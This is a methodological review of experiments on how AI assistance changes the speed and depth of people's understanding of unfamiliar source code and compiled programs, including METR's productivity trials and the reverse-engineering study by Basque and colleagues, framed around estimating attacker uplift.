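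Liesefeld and Janczyk used simulations to compare several measures that combine speed and accuracy. According to the Psychonomic Society's *How accurate does the tortoise have to be to beat the hare?*, all but one changed when people merely traded accuracy for speed, which these measures are supposed to correct for. The exception was the balanced integration score. It expresses accuracy and time as standard deviations from the average of everyone in the experiment, then subtracts time from accuracy. The score has no natural unit and measures only how someone did relative to the other participants, so it can't be used to calculate a speed-up factor or to compare results across studies.

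A study that gives an understanding rate should therefore also give the score and the time separately, so that readers can see whether people with AI learned more, finished sooner, or both. The ratio of the two groups' times measures the speed-up only if both groups reached the same score, because otherwise they stopped at different levels of understanding. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same time and comparing scores, or by measuring how long everyone takes to reach the same standard. Time to a correct answer, the second proxy in the table above, does the latter on a small scale.

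Even a separate score doesn't show which facts the reader found. Someone building an exploit needs to understand the code around the flaw, but a reader can misunderstand that code and still earn points for understanding other parts of the program.

### What AI does to each proxy

All these proxies are valid only if the answer comes from the reader's own mental model. A person with AI can pass on an answer without understanding it. For this reason, Arvan and colleagues barred their students from using AI, so their correlations apply only to people working without it.

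Their best proxy may be one of the easiest tasks to hand to an AI model. Someone with a capable model can paste in 20 lines, ask what the code will output and copy the reply. The answer will usually be right, and most of the recorded time will be typing and waiting. A very short time may now mean that the reader never looked at the code, rather than that they found it easy.

Summaries and checklists have the same weakness. In the experiment by Basque and colleagues, participants who had the AI used it in the same workspace where they wrote their accounts, so a grader who sees only the finished account can't tell whether a participant identified an algorithm from their own reading or took the answer from the model. The best AI agents tested by Doria and colleagues matched top human analysts on the same checklist while working alone, so a high score doesn't require a person.

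Traces of a person's work, such as the names and comments they add to code, also become harder to interpret when a model can produce them. Basque and colleagues found that participants who added more names and comments by hand tended to have higher understanding scores, but found no such relationship for those the model inserted. Counting all the annotations in a file would therefore mix a sign of understanding with annotations that a participant can produce by clicking a menu item.

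In Scalabrino's data, readers who had only the code already overrated their understanding. A clear, confident explanation from a model could plausibly raise self-ratings either by helping people understand a program or by making them feel that they understand it when they could not answer questions about it.

Physiological signals are harder to fake but no easier to interpret. If people using AI show less mental effort, the model may have made the code easier to understand, or the people may have stopped trying to understand it. Eye-tracking can at least record whether they looked at the code.

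### Testing with the AI present or removed

An experimenter can test people while they still have the AI, or let them work with it and take it away before the test. No published study seems to have compared the two approaches directly, so the argument for each depends on what it measures.

After spending an hour on a program with a model's help, a person might correctly answer nine out of ten questions about it with the model still available, but only three without it. Both scores are valid, but the first measures what the person and the model can do together, while the second measures what the person has learned. Qiao and colleagues found a milder version of this gap among students, who completed more work with Copilot but showed no matching gain in comprehension.

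When measuring attack capability, it is usually better to let participants use the AI during the test. Attackers can use AI during an attack, so a test that removes it could badly understate what they can do. If they can get correct answers about a program whenever they need them, it may not matter that they couldn't answer the same questions without the AI.

But such a test can't show that the person's understanding raised their capability. Showing that requires testing them without the AI. If people do well with the model and badly without it, that is evidence against the share claim, at least if only human understanding counts. If the model's understanding counts too, the test partly measures the model, and the result may change with the next model release even if the people stay the same.

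If the experimenter takes away people's notes and renamed variables along with the AI, the test becomes one of memory. Arvan and colleagues kept the code on the screen during the questions to avoid this. Deciding whether to allow notes is harder when the AI wrote some of them, because a person can read out a note without understanding it, just as they could read out a reply in a chat window.

Some attacks also depend directly on what the attacker understands without the model. A model may explain a program but refuse to help exploit it, or the provider may close the attacker's account halfway through. The attacker then has to rely on what they have already learned, unless they can switch to another model. A test with the AI removed comes closer to measuring what such an attacker could do next.

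## Comparing people with and without AI

To measure uplift, researchers need to know how long people took to understand a program with AI and how long the same people would have taken without it. They can't observe both, because once someone has understood a program, it is no longer unfamiliar to them. They therefore compare different people, or the same people on different tasks, and try to make AI the only systematic difference.

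Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't isn't enough to measure how much AI helps. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), social scientists who chose to adopt coding agents produced more research than those who did not, but the early adopters may have been more productive to begin with.

### Randomising people

Random assignment deals with this problem, even for differences that nobody thought to measure. The Anthropic researchers recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents, gave 400 of them at random access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. The same design suits comprehension studies because each person needs to read a program only once.

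The researchers randomised access to the agent, but the control group could still use AI. Of those given access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. If AI halved the analysis time of everyone who used it, the group with access would still average only about 4% less time than the control group, because the groups differed so little in their use of AI. Researchers can supervise a control group during a comprehension experiment that lasts an afternoon, but can hardly do so for months.

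The result also depends on what the researchers count. The group with access started 14% more empirical projects, but had not submitted or posted more papers.

### Using each person as their own control

Experts differ greatly in speed, so two small groups can differ by chance even after random assignment. In a crossover design, each person works on two programs, one with AI and one without, and the researchers compare that person's two times. A slow reader is slow in both sessions, so their slowness has little effect on the comparison.

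But the programs may not be equally hard, and people get faster with practice, as Arvan and colleagues' students did. Suppose that program A takes 60 minutes without AI and program B takes 80, that practice saves 10 minutes in the second session, and that AI saves 20 minutes on either program. There are four ways to arrange the sessions:

| First session | Second session | Apparent saving from AI |
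|---|---|---|
| A without AI: 60 min | B with AI: 50 min | 10 min |
| B without AI: 80 min | A with AI: 30 min | 50 min |
| A with AI: 40 min | B without AI: 70 min | 30 min |
| B with AI: 60 min | A without AI: 50 min | −10 min |

With a quarter of the participants in each arrangement, the average saving is the correct 20 minutes. If the experimenter swaps the programs but always puts the AI session last, the average is 30 minutes, because it also includes the benefit of practice.

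Balancing the order doesn't help if people learn techniques from the AI that they then use without it. If those who start with AI become another 10 minutes faster in their unaided session, the average saving in this example falls to 15 minutes. A break between sessions may cure tiredness, but it won't make people forget a useful technique.

Matching the programs is also difficult. Two programs that take people equally long may not be equally easy for a model, which may have seen something very similar to one of them in training. Recruiting more people doesn't solve this. An experiment with two programs, such as Basque and colleagues' study of reverse engineering, measures the effect of AI on those two programs, and the effect may differ on others.

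### Randomising tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Each developer listed many real bugs and features they wanted to work on, broke up anything that would take over two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for each task.

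The developers were paid $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The tasks were fixed before the coin flip, so AI could not make people look more productive by changing what they counted as a task. Some earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can go up without anyone getting more done. Others had given everyone the same artificial task. Peng and colleagues, for example, asked developers to build a very basic web server and found that AI made them 56% faster, but the model had probably seen a lot of similar code in training. Experiments that use published security puzzles risk the same problem.

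Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to allow for the difficulty of each task. Their model was

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error,

where AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed it and 0 otherwise. The percentage change in time is then e^β − 1. The result was that tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Simply dividing the average times would have given 34%, because the tasks that drew AI happened to be somewhat harder by the developers' own forecasts.

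The design has weaknesses. Developers chose the order of their tasks after the coin flip, so they might have left the AI tasks for when they were tired. They also knew which tasks allowed AI, and several said that being in an experiment made them use it more than was helpful. Some tasks were loosely defined, so developers may have done more work on them when they could use AI. They wrote 47% more code for each hour a task was forecast to take when AI was allowed, though the difference was not statistically significant.

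Unfinished tasks could also have biased the result. Developers didn't finish seven tasks they had committed to do without AI and six they had committed to do with it. But those who finished all their tasks were still 21% slower with AI, so unfinished tasks probably don't explain the slowdown.

### Felt and measured speed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, which was wrong by about 40 percentage points. Outside experts made worse forecasts, with economics experts predicting a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

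The developers misjudged the difference AI made, although they were fairly good at estimating how long tasks would take. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6.

One participant, Domenic, maintains jsdom, a web browser imitation with about a million lines of code, and has written about doing 19 tasks on it. Domenic found that AI turned repetitive work into a sort of game of getting the agent to do everything, which was more fun than typing similar code repeatedly, but doubts that it was faster. The agent ignored the project's conventions and got stuck on simple errors, and one job that Domenic expected to take 30 minutes took more than four hours. Jobs done without AI sometimes overran too, so this one case proves little, but Domenic's account may explain how people can waste time without noticing.

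More recent self-reports are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, and METR suspects this is because they remembered the earlier trial. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also objected to the company's reliance on a staff survey, partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately.

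It would be wrong to subtract 40 points from every survey, because METR knows of only one study that has measured felt and actual gains in the same people, its own trial of early-2025 tools. The workers surveyed in 2026 may be exaggerating a gain that is still large. But we can't calculate a speed-up factor from a comprehension study that reports only that experts felt faster.

### Why METR distrusted its second trial

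METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and largely the same design. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered 143 repositories (project codebases) and more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The table shows them converted to speed-up factors, where a number above 1 means people were faster with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speed-up factor (interval) |
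|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

METR reported "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign confusingly means less time. Domenic uses the opposite convention for the first trial's interval, with minus signs that mean slower. Readers have both overstated and understated the -18% result. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that present it as an established 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the returning developers' estimate as essentially unchanged, although it went from 19% more time to 18% less.

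Both intervals in the second trial include zero effect. METR's larger concern was that the developers and tasks in the trial were no longer representative. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably added to the refusals.

Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

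Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. The ten tasks take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speed-up factor of 2.8. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, it will find no speed-up.

Developers also started running several agents at once, or doing unrelated work while they waited for an agent, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks that the coin flip had assigned to the no-AI group, and one finished none of them.

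METR concluded that AI probably helped these developers more than the estimates suggest, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much more. To gauge the size of the problem, TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then estimated a speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half the relevant work was missing and resembled the most favourable work in the data. This estimate doesn't cover tasks unlike any that developers submitted, such as those that would take 20 hours without AI.

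In a comprehension experiment, the researchers can choose the programs, so participants can't withhold the ones on which AI would help most. But experts can still refuse to take part, and those who rely most on AI have the most reason to. They may be the people whose uplift matters most. METR considered assigning each developer to work with AI on every task or on none, but expected this to cause more refusals and make effects harder to detect. It thought shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay might help.

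Recruiting experts raises another difficulty, because an expert in the work can be a beginner with the AI. Only 44% of the developers in the first trial had used Cursor before. Domenic's employer, Google, did not allow its staff to use most outside AI coding tools at work. METR gave the participants some training, and those who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the rest. Still, a study needs to report participants' experience with both the work and the AI.

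### Which tools, and when the clock stops

In the first trial, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. This resembles normal work, but the trial therefore measured the effect of being allowed to use AI rather than the effect of using it. Developers gave a model no instructions in about one in six of the 44 recorded sessions where AI was allowed, and they made some use of AI in three of the 54 recorded sessions where it wasn't.

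Requiring everyone to use the same model and tools makes the experiment easier for other researchers to repeat. But some experts will be using software they don't know or wouldn't have chosen, and the results will go out of date when better models appear. In an uplift study meant to inform judgments about attackers, a weak or badly configured model could make the danger look smaller than it is.

Researchers also have to decide when a task is finished. In the first trial, developers counted the time they spent on corrections after a colleague reviewed their work. Without that time, hasty work with AI might have looked faster than it was. Corrections took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, though the difference was not statistically significant. Developers timed themselves, but their reports closely matched the recordings. For tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25%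 by video length and 24% by self-report.

Timing is more complicated when the AI works alone for part of the task. Suppose an analyst spends five minutes instructing an agent, does something else for 40 minutes, and then checks the agent's report for 15. The task takes an hour, but only 20 minutes of the analyst's time. The hour matters to an attacker racing to use a flaw before the victim fixes it, but the 20 minutes matter more for Ptacek's argument that a shortage of expert attention has protected software.

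METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts to estimate how long seven staff members spent working with Claude Code. It counted each ten-minute period in which a person typed at least one message, and counted it only once even if they were directing several agents. A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. The resulting speedup factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor also ran the most agents at once, averaging more than two. Trials in which people do one task at a time may therefore understate the speedup from AI.

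METR treats these factors as rough upper limits because people use AI where they expect it to help, and also for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) illustrates the second problem with an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing four documents and half making four code changes. If AI makes the code changes twice as fast, the same work takes six hours, an uplift of 33%. But if the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, they now make eight code changes. That day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the uplift looks like 50%. Under simple assumptions, the gain in value is between 33% and 50%.

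A comprehension study can have the same problem if participants choose their own programs. People with AI may pick programs they would never have tried to read without it, because AI explains them well. Giving everyone the same programs prevents this, but then the study doesn't measure any benefit attackers get from switching to targets that AI has made easier.

METR's latest experiment gave all participants the same task and compared two AI models, with no group working without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up factor of 1.8.

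Nobody had to give up AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. However, the experiment compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. It also requires a continuous measure of progress, in this case how fast the script runs. Measuring comprehension this way would mean testing people repeatedly as they read, and the questions might teach them what to look for.

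METR also studied AI's effect on a whole company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal performance data, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the main estimate as progress at about twice the previous pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment concerns the pace of a company's research, so it can't supply the missing comparison between individuals with and without AI.

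### From familiar code to unfamiliar code

None of METR's trials measured how fast people understand code that is new to them. The developers in the first trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years and contributed 1,500 changes each. They already understood much of the code, so AI could save them little time understanding it. They also knew things that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for older software to work. The models lacked this knowledge, and the developers had to correct the results.

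The trial provides some evidence that familiarity matters. AI slowed developers down more on types of task they had a lot of experience with and on work they said they could do from memory. One developer was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code changes) for the first time and estimated that AI had saved three hours. Another discovered through AI that their own project contained a useful testing function.

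Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI greatly speeding up work in unfamiliar codebases, which doesn't mean they found such a speed-up. The developers rated their own experience, only for the later tasks, and the ratings concern the type of task more than knowledge of the codebase. The trial was also too small to support firm conclusions about groups of tasks.

Being unfamiliar with the code could also make AI more or less helpful. A newcomer has more to gain from an explanation but is less likely to notice when it is wrong. A maintainer who gets a bad answer about their own project may reject it at once, whereas an outsider might spend an hour following it. The developers also had to change the code to a high standard, while someone looking for a vulnerability may only need to understand one part of it. The 19% slowdown is therefore no reason to think that AI slows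 attackers down, and we can't use the later estimates to work out how much it might speed them up.

### What a small sample can miss

There are few experts in reverse engineering and their time is expensive, so studies of them tend to be small. Suppose that about two-thirds of experts finish a program within a factor of two of the typical time, and that AI makes them 1.5 times as fast. A study that randomly assigns eight experts to use AI and eight to work without it would have only about a 20% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would need about 47 people in each group to have an 80% chance. If AI halved the time instead, the study would still need about 17 in each group.

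The assumed spread is only an illustration, but it shows why "no significant difference" is often a poor reason to conclude that AI doesn't help. Small studies can also mislead when they do find an effect. With eight people in each group, the estimated speed-up factor would have to be at least roughly 2.1 to be significant. If the true factor is 1.5, any significant estimate will probably be too large.

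Crossover designs need far fewer people. If experts' times on the two programs have a correlation of 0.7, about 16 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the same 1.5-fold speed-up, compared with 94 in two separate groups. The study needs more people if the correlation is weaker or if AI helps some people much more than others.

Giving each person more tasks also helps, but only up to a point. The first METR trial had 246 tasks done by only 16 people, and a different 16 might have benefited more or less from AI. When Becker and colleagues allowed for this in their calculation, the interval was somewhat wider. In the second trial, the returning developers' results are compatible with anything from a speed-up factor of 1.61 to a slight slowdown.

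Results for subgroups are even more fragile. Becker and colleagues at first had only one developer with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor, and that developer was about 25% faster with AI. This suggested that practice might turn the slowdown into a speed-up. After publication, a second developer corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and including them changed the estimate for the experienced group from a speed-up of about 25% to about zero.

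## Results for people reading source code

METR's trials mostly timed developers on projects they already knew. In other experiments, people worked with unfamiliar source code, could use AI for some of the work, and were tested on what they understood. They often got more done with AI. None of the experiments below found a statistically significant gain in understanding, but most were too small, or their tests too easy, to rule one out.

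### Getting more done without understanding more

In *Using an LLM to Help With Code Understanding*, Nam, Macvean and colleagues (2024) gave 32 people two Python programs, 43 and 101 lines long, that used unfamiliar graphics libraries. For one program, participants had a plugin that explained code using GPT-3.5, and for the other they had a web search engine. With the plugin they completed significantly more of the small changes the researchers asked for, but they were not significantly faster and did no better on a quiz about the code. When the researchers analysed students and professionals separately, only the professionals completed significantly more changes with the plugin. Only one of the 16 professionals was primarily a software engineer.

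Qiao and colleagues tested comprehension more thoroughly. Fifteen graduate students had 30 minutes to add a feature to a 3,818-line web application without Copilot, and another 30 minutes to add a similar feature with it. Each feature had three parts. Students finished the first part in an average of 632 seconds with Copilot and 1,282 seconds without, a speed-up factor of about 2. Their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automated tests with Copilot and 4.2 without.

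After each round, the students took a ten-minute comprehension test with questions such as which files a programmer would have to change to add an error message, and how the application would behave if someone removed a block of code. The students averaged 7.27 points out of 15 after using Copilot and 7.86 after working without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eight students did worse with Copilot and seven did better. Both rounds had the same time limit, so the scores are also a rough measure of how much the students learned in a fixed time with and without Copilot.

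The students always did the round without Copilot first. By the second round they had already spent half an hour in the same application, so some of the speed-up may come from practice. That practice should also have raised their second comprehension score, which makes the lack of improvement more surprising, unless they were getting tired.

The students were trying to add a feature, not to learn how the application worked, and ten of the fifteen said Copilot had not helped them understand it. One student's code passed all 13 tests, but the student had copied Copilot's first answer and scored only 5 points for comprehension. In the Copilot round, students with higher comprehension scores went back 4.7 times as often as those with lower scores to look at code after writing it. They spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 24% for the lower-scoring students. Checking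 the code may have helped them understand it, but students who understood more may also have been better able to check it.

Results were similar for a larger program. Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (*ChatGPT*, 2026) asked ten advanced students, with an average of 2.6 years of industry experience, to repair the user registration in a program of 35,000 lines and 227 files. Three of the five who could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o finished, compared with one of the five who could use only the web. If ChatGPT made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time.

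The researchers graded each person's understanding from their answers to questions and their sketch of the system. The groups with and without ChatGPT each had one person with high understanding, three with medium and one with low. Among the people with medium understanding, two of the three with ChatGPT succeeded at the task, and none of the three without it did. ChatGPT may have helped people finish the task without understanding the program better, but the groups were very small.

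Both groups spent about two-thirds of their time understanding the code, so there was no sign that ChatGPT reduced that share. The fastest participant to finish took 29 minutes, had no AI, and began by trying out the application and tracing what happened when a user registered.

ChatGPT also sometimes made things worse. It misidentified a piece of code for one participant, who spent an hour trying to debug the resulting error. Another participant misread correct advice and changed the wrong function, but ChatGPT kept repeating the advice until they understood.

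### When understanding is the task

Asking AI about code did not raise students' scores on questions about it in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026). The 20 students each read six Java snippets of about 30 to 70 lines. For half of the snippets, they could ask Google's Gemini anything while reading. They then answered four multiple-choice questions without AI, with the code still on the screen. They averaged 3.22 correct answers after using Gemini and 3.23 after reading alone. People may still learn more by having AI explain code than by having AI write it.

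The experiment is weak evidence that Gemini didn't help. Students got all four questions right on about half of the snippets, with or without AI, so many scores had no room to improve. The experiment also couldn't show whether AI helped students understand the code sooner, because they had to spend a minimum of 2.5 to 3.5 minutes reading each snippet, depending on its length.

White and colleagues also measured mental effort. A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder buzzed every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when their main task takes up more attention. Reaction times were 11.2% longer for snippets read with Gemini, even though the researchers excluded periods when students were typing. Yet the students did not rate these snippets as significantly more demanding or difficult.

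The extra effort may have come from reading both the code and Gemini's replies and comparing them. Reaction times were still 6.9% longer during the quiz, when Gemini was no longer available. White and colleagues suggest that the students had built weaker mental models and had to work harder to answer, but accept that higher effort can also mean deeper engagement. Weaker mental models are a possible explanation, but the students' scores were no lower. Half of the students rarely or never used language models, so people with more practice might find using one less tiring.

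*TARS* (Todisco, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring how much faster people understand code with AI. It tested an assistant, also called TARS, that explains code inside the editor and adjusts its explanations to the reader's experience. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model. Eighteen practitioners, researchers and students each explained four Java snippets in their own words, two with TARS and two without AI. They took an average of 224 seconds with TARS and 304 without, a speed-up factor of 1.36. Graders judged seven explanations fully correct with TARS and four without, and most of the others partly correct.

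The abstract reports that people were 26% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). The test may have missed a real effect because it treated the two sets of times as coming from different people, although every participant contributed to both. Participants could not copy the assistant's text and were told not to repeat it word for word, but they could still paraphrase an explanation they didn't understand. Todisco and colleagues also report a lower mental workload with TARS, but participants rated their workload only for TARS, and the researchers compared these ratings with the scale's midpoint rather than with unaided reading.

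### Understanding code produced with a model

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well people understood code they had just produced with a model. The 35 participants included students, university staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method alone and produced another with help from the open-weight model Qwen3-32B in a chat window. For a third method, they read only a description of what it should do.

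The researchers then planted four errors in each of each participant's two methods and five in a prepared version of the third, and asked participants to find them without AI. Participants did not know beforehand that the study was about comprehension, so they had no reason to memorise their code.

| Code | Errors found | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
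| Produced with the model | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The three times are estimates that allow for differences between participants and tasks, and they differ significantly from each other. People took about 2.7 times as long per error in unseen code as in their own, although one sentence in the paper reverses this comparison.

Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in code produced with the model. People who took more of their final code from the model, or copied more of the task description into their prompts, also took longer to find errors.

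Using the model still saved time overall. Participants took about 14.5 minutes to produce a method with it and 24.7 minutes without it. When they used it, they spent only about half a minute longer looking for errors afterwards, but they also missed more of them. These drawbacks could be greater in a program too large to reread in two minutes.

Other researchers have found that people understand code less well when AI does more of the work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. Those who used the agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code. Oertel and colleagues report that Shen and Tamkin found lower quiz scores among developers who learned an unfamiliar library with AI, but that Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension.

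These results don't measure how much AI helps someone read unfamiliar code. Reading the unseen method was closest to an attacker's situation, but nobody had AI while doing it. The experiment does suggest that people who have a model write code understand some of it, though less than if they had written it themselves.

### Whether the difference matters for attack

A person can finish a task sooner without understanding the program sooner. This becomes a problem for a company when someone later has to repair or extend code that nobody on the team understands. It may be less of a problem for an attacker, who might use an exploit once and never have to maintain it.

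An attacker may also need only one fact about a program. Suppose a comprehension test covers 15 facts, only one of which matters for an attack. One person reads the code for an hour without AI and learns eight facts, including that one. Another asks a model the right question and learns only that fact, in ten minutes. The second person scores 1 instead of 8 but gets what the attack requires in a sixth of the time.

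The lack of a comprehension gain in these experiments is only weak evidence that AI wouldn't help an attacker understand what they need to. The test questions were mostly about the code in general, and none of the experiments measured how long people took to establish a particular fact relevant to security.

But the person in the example already knew what to ask. Reading the code led the analyst in Votipka and colleagues' study to wonder whether a program could read memory before anything had been written there. Someone who understood the program less well might never have thought of that question. They could ask the model to look for flaws, but then any gain would not come mainly from their own understanding.

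The effect of AI may also depend on what people need to understand about the code. A programmer adding a feature needs to know where to make the change, while an attacker looking for a vulnerability often has to predict what a program will do in a situation its developers did not plan for. Qiao and colleagues asked students separately about where to make changes and about what would happen if code were removed. Students whose performance improved most with Copilot tended to improve on the first type of question (a correlation of 0.50) and get worse on the second (−0.57). Neither correlation was significant once the researchers corrected for testing five types of question, so it is only a hypothesis that AI affects the two differently. If so, people who let AI do the work lose the kind of understanding an attacker needs most.

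The one fact also has to be correct. Anderson and colleagues' participant lost an hour to a mistake by ChatGPT. An attacker who can run the program may be able to check a specific answer quickly, and would then lose less time to such mistakes.

### From students and snippets to experts and large systems

Most of these experiments used code that a person can read in a few minutes. Even the 35,000-line program is small next to jsdom, the roughly million-line project from METR's first trial. With a 50-line snippet, the reader can paste everything into a chat window and check the reply against the code. In a large system, the reader first has to find the relevant code. AI could help more there, because it can search faster than a person, or help less, because its explanation may leave out a file elsewhere in the system that changes the answer.

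The experiments were also short. Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues (2026), in *GazePrinter*, asked novice programmers how long they usually take to understand a new codebase. Their experiment tested a tool that shows novices where experts looked in the code, rather than AI assistance. They did not ask all 40 participants about time. Eight answers were in minutes, fourteen in hours, eight in days, four in weeks and two in months, and one person reported needing a year.

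The answers differ so much partly because people had worked on codebases of different sizes, and partly because some meant getting an overview while others meant understanding the code well enough to change it. These are novices' recollections, so we can't infer from them how long an expert would need. But they suggest that an experiment lasting an hour or two often covers only the beginning of what people mean by understanding a codebase. Five participants said they read only as much as a task requires, which is probably closer to how an attacker reads.

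Results for students may not carry over to experts. Experts recognise familiar structures without help, so an explanation may save them less time, but they may also ask better questions. In the experiment by Nam and colleagues, professionals used more precise technical terms in their prompts than students did, and the researchers thought this might partly explain why the professionals benefited more.

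In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) had ten experienced developers use Copilot's coding agent to add features to an unfamiliar web application, in sessions of up to two and a quarter hours, and then explain their solutions. For eight of them, performance and understanding were either both high or both low. Of the other two, one produced code that passed most of the tests but couldn't explain it, and the other gave a good explanation of code that passed few of them. Experienced developers can therefore also complete work they don't understand, though this was rare in the sample. Since all ten used the agent, the study can't show whether using it changed how much or how fast they understood.

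Companies have data on professionals working in large repositories, but these data tend to measure tasks rather than understanding. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft tracks the work of tens of thousands of developers. One measure is how long a new engineer takes to submit a first change to the team's code. Fixing a typo counts, so new engineers can reach this point sooner without understanding the codebase any sooner.

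The experiments are also limited because they used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 Nano and Qwen3-32B, which are all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model should give more accurate explanations, which would help people who want to understand the code. It can also finish more of the work on its own, which gives people less reason to try to understand the code themselves.

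## Results for people reading compiled programs

Compiled programs lack most of the names and comments that help people read source code, so a model that can supply them might help reverse engineers more than it helped the programmers in the previous section. The study by Basque and colleagues (NDSS 2026) comes closest to measuring how much faster experts understand an unfamiliar program with AI. It found a large gain for novices and no significant gain for experts.

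### What reverse engineers ask models to do

Basque and colleagues began with an online survey of 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About 43% were students, and 41% had more than three years' experience. When asked whether the models were useful, 68% answered "sometimes yes, sometimes no", 24% yes and 8% no. Respondents most often asked a model to summarise a function. They liked the explanations of decompiled code and the suggested variable names, but complained about wrong answers that wasted their time and about superficial ones, especially when the code was long, mathematical or deliberately obscured.

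The researchers then built the most common uses into a plugin for IDA Pro, a widely used program that combines a disassembler and a decompiler. Users could right-click a function to have a model summarise it, check whether it was a well-known algorithm, rename it or its variables, look for vulnerabilities, or explain a library function. The plugin also had a chat box for other questions.

### The experiment

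Fifty-one survey respondents took part in the experiment. The researchers excluded two for empty or irrelevant accounts and one for running a program, which left 24 self-described experts and 24 novices. The experts had an average of six years' experience and the novices had two, so the novices were not new to reverse engineering.

Each participant analysed two small programs, a network server and an encrypted file manager, in random order. Participants could use the AI features on only one of the two, chosen at random. Each program had 26 functions and between 400 and 500 lines of source code, which participants could not see. Thirteen experienced reverse engineers, who were not participants, helped make the programs realistic and equally difficult. Participants worked in a remote desktop with IDA Pro and a text editor, and could not run the programs. They could choose among several AI models,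 including GPT-4o (the default) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Each program protected a hidden text. Participants had to explain how to retrieve it but did not retrieve it themselves, and they stopped when they were satisfied with their understanding. The researchers recorded 109 hours of work and 1,517 queries to the models. Experts and novices made similar numbers of queries (728 and 789), according to Basque and colleagues' conference slides.

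The checklist for each program had seven facts worth one point each, and a fully correct solution earned an eighth point. Some facts were about what the program did with its data, and others were about its weaknesses. Five of the fourteen facts across the two programs were names of standard algorithms. Two researchers scored every account independently and gave identical points to 82 of the 96. They report agreeing on 753 of the 768 points, or 98%, although the disagreements they list imply 752. This agreement shows that the graders could apply the checklist consistently, but not that it lists the right facts.

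### How far novices caught up

Novices' understanding rate, measured in checklist points per minute, averaged 0.07 with AI and 0.04 without it. Basque and colleagues calculate the improvement as 98.55% (p = 0.03). The rate of novices with AI did not differ significantly from that of experts, whether or not the experts had AI.

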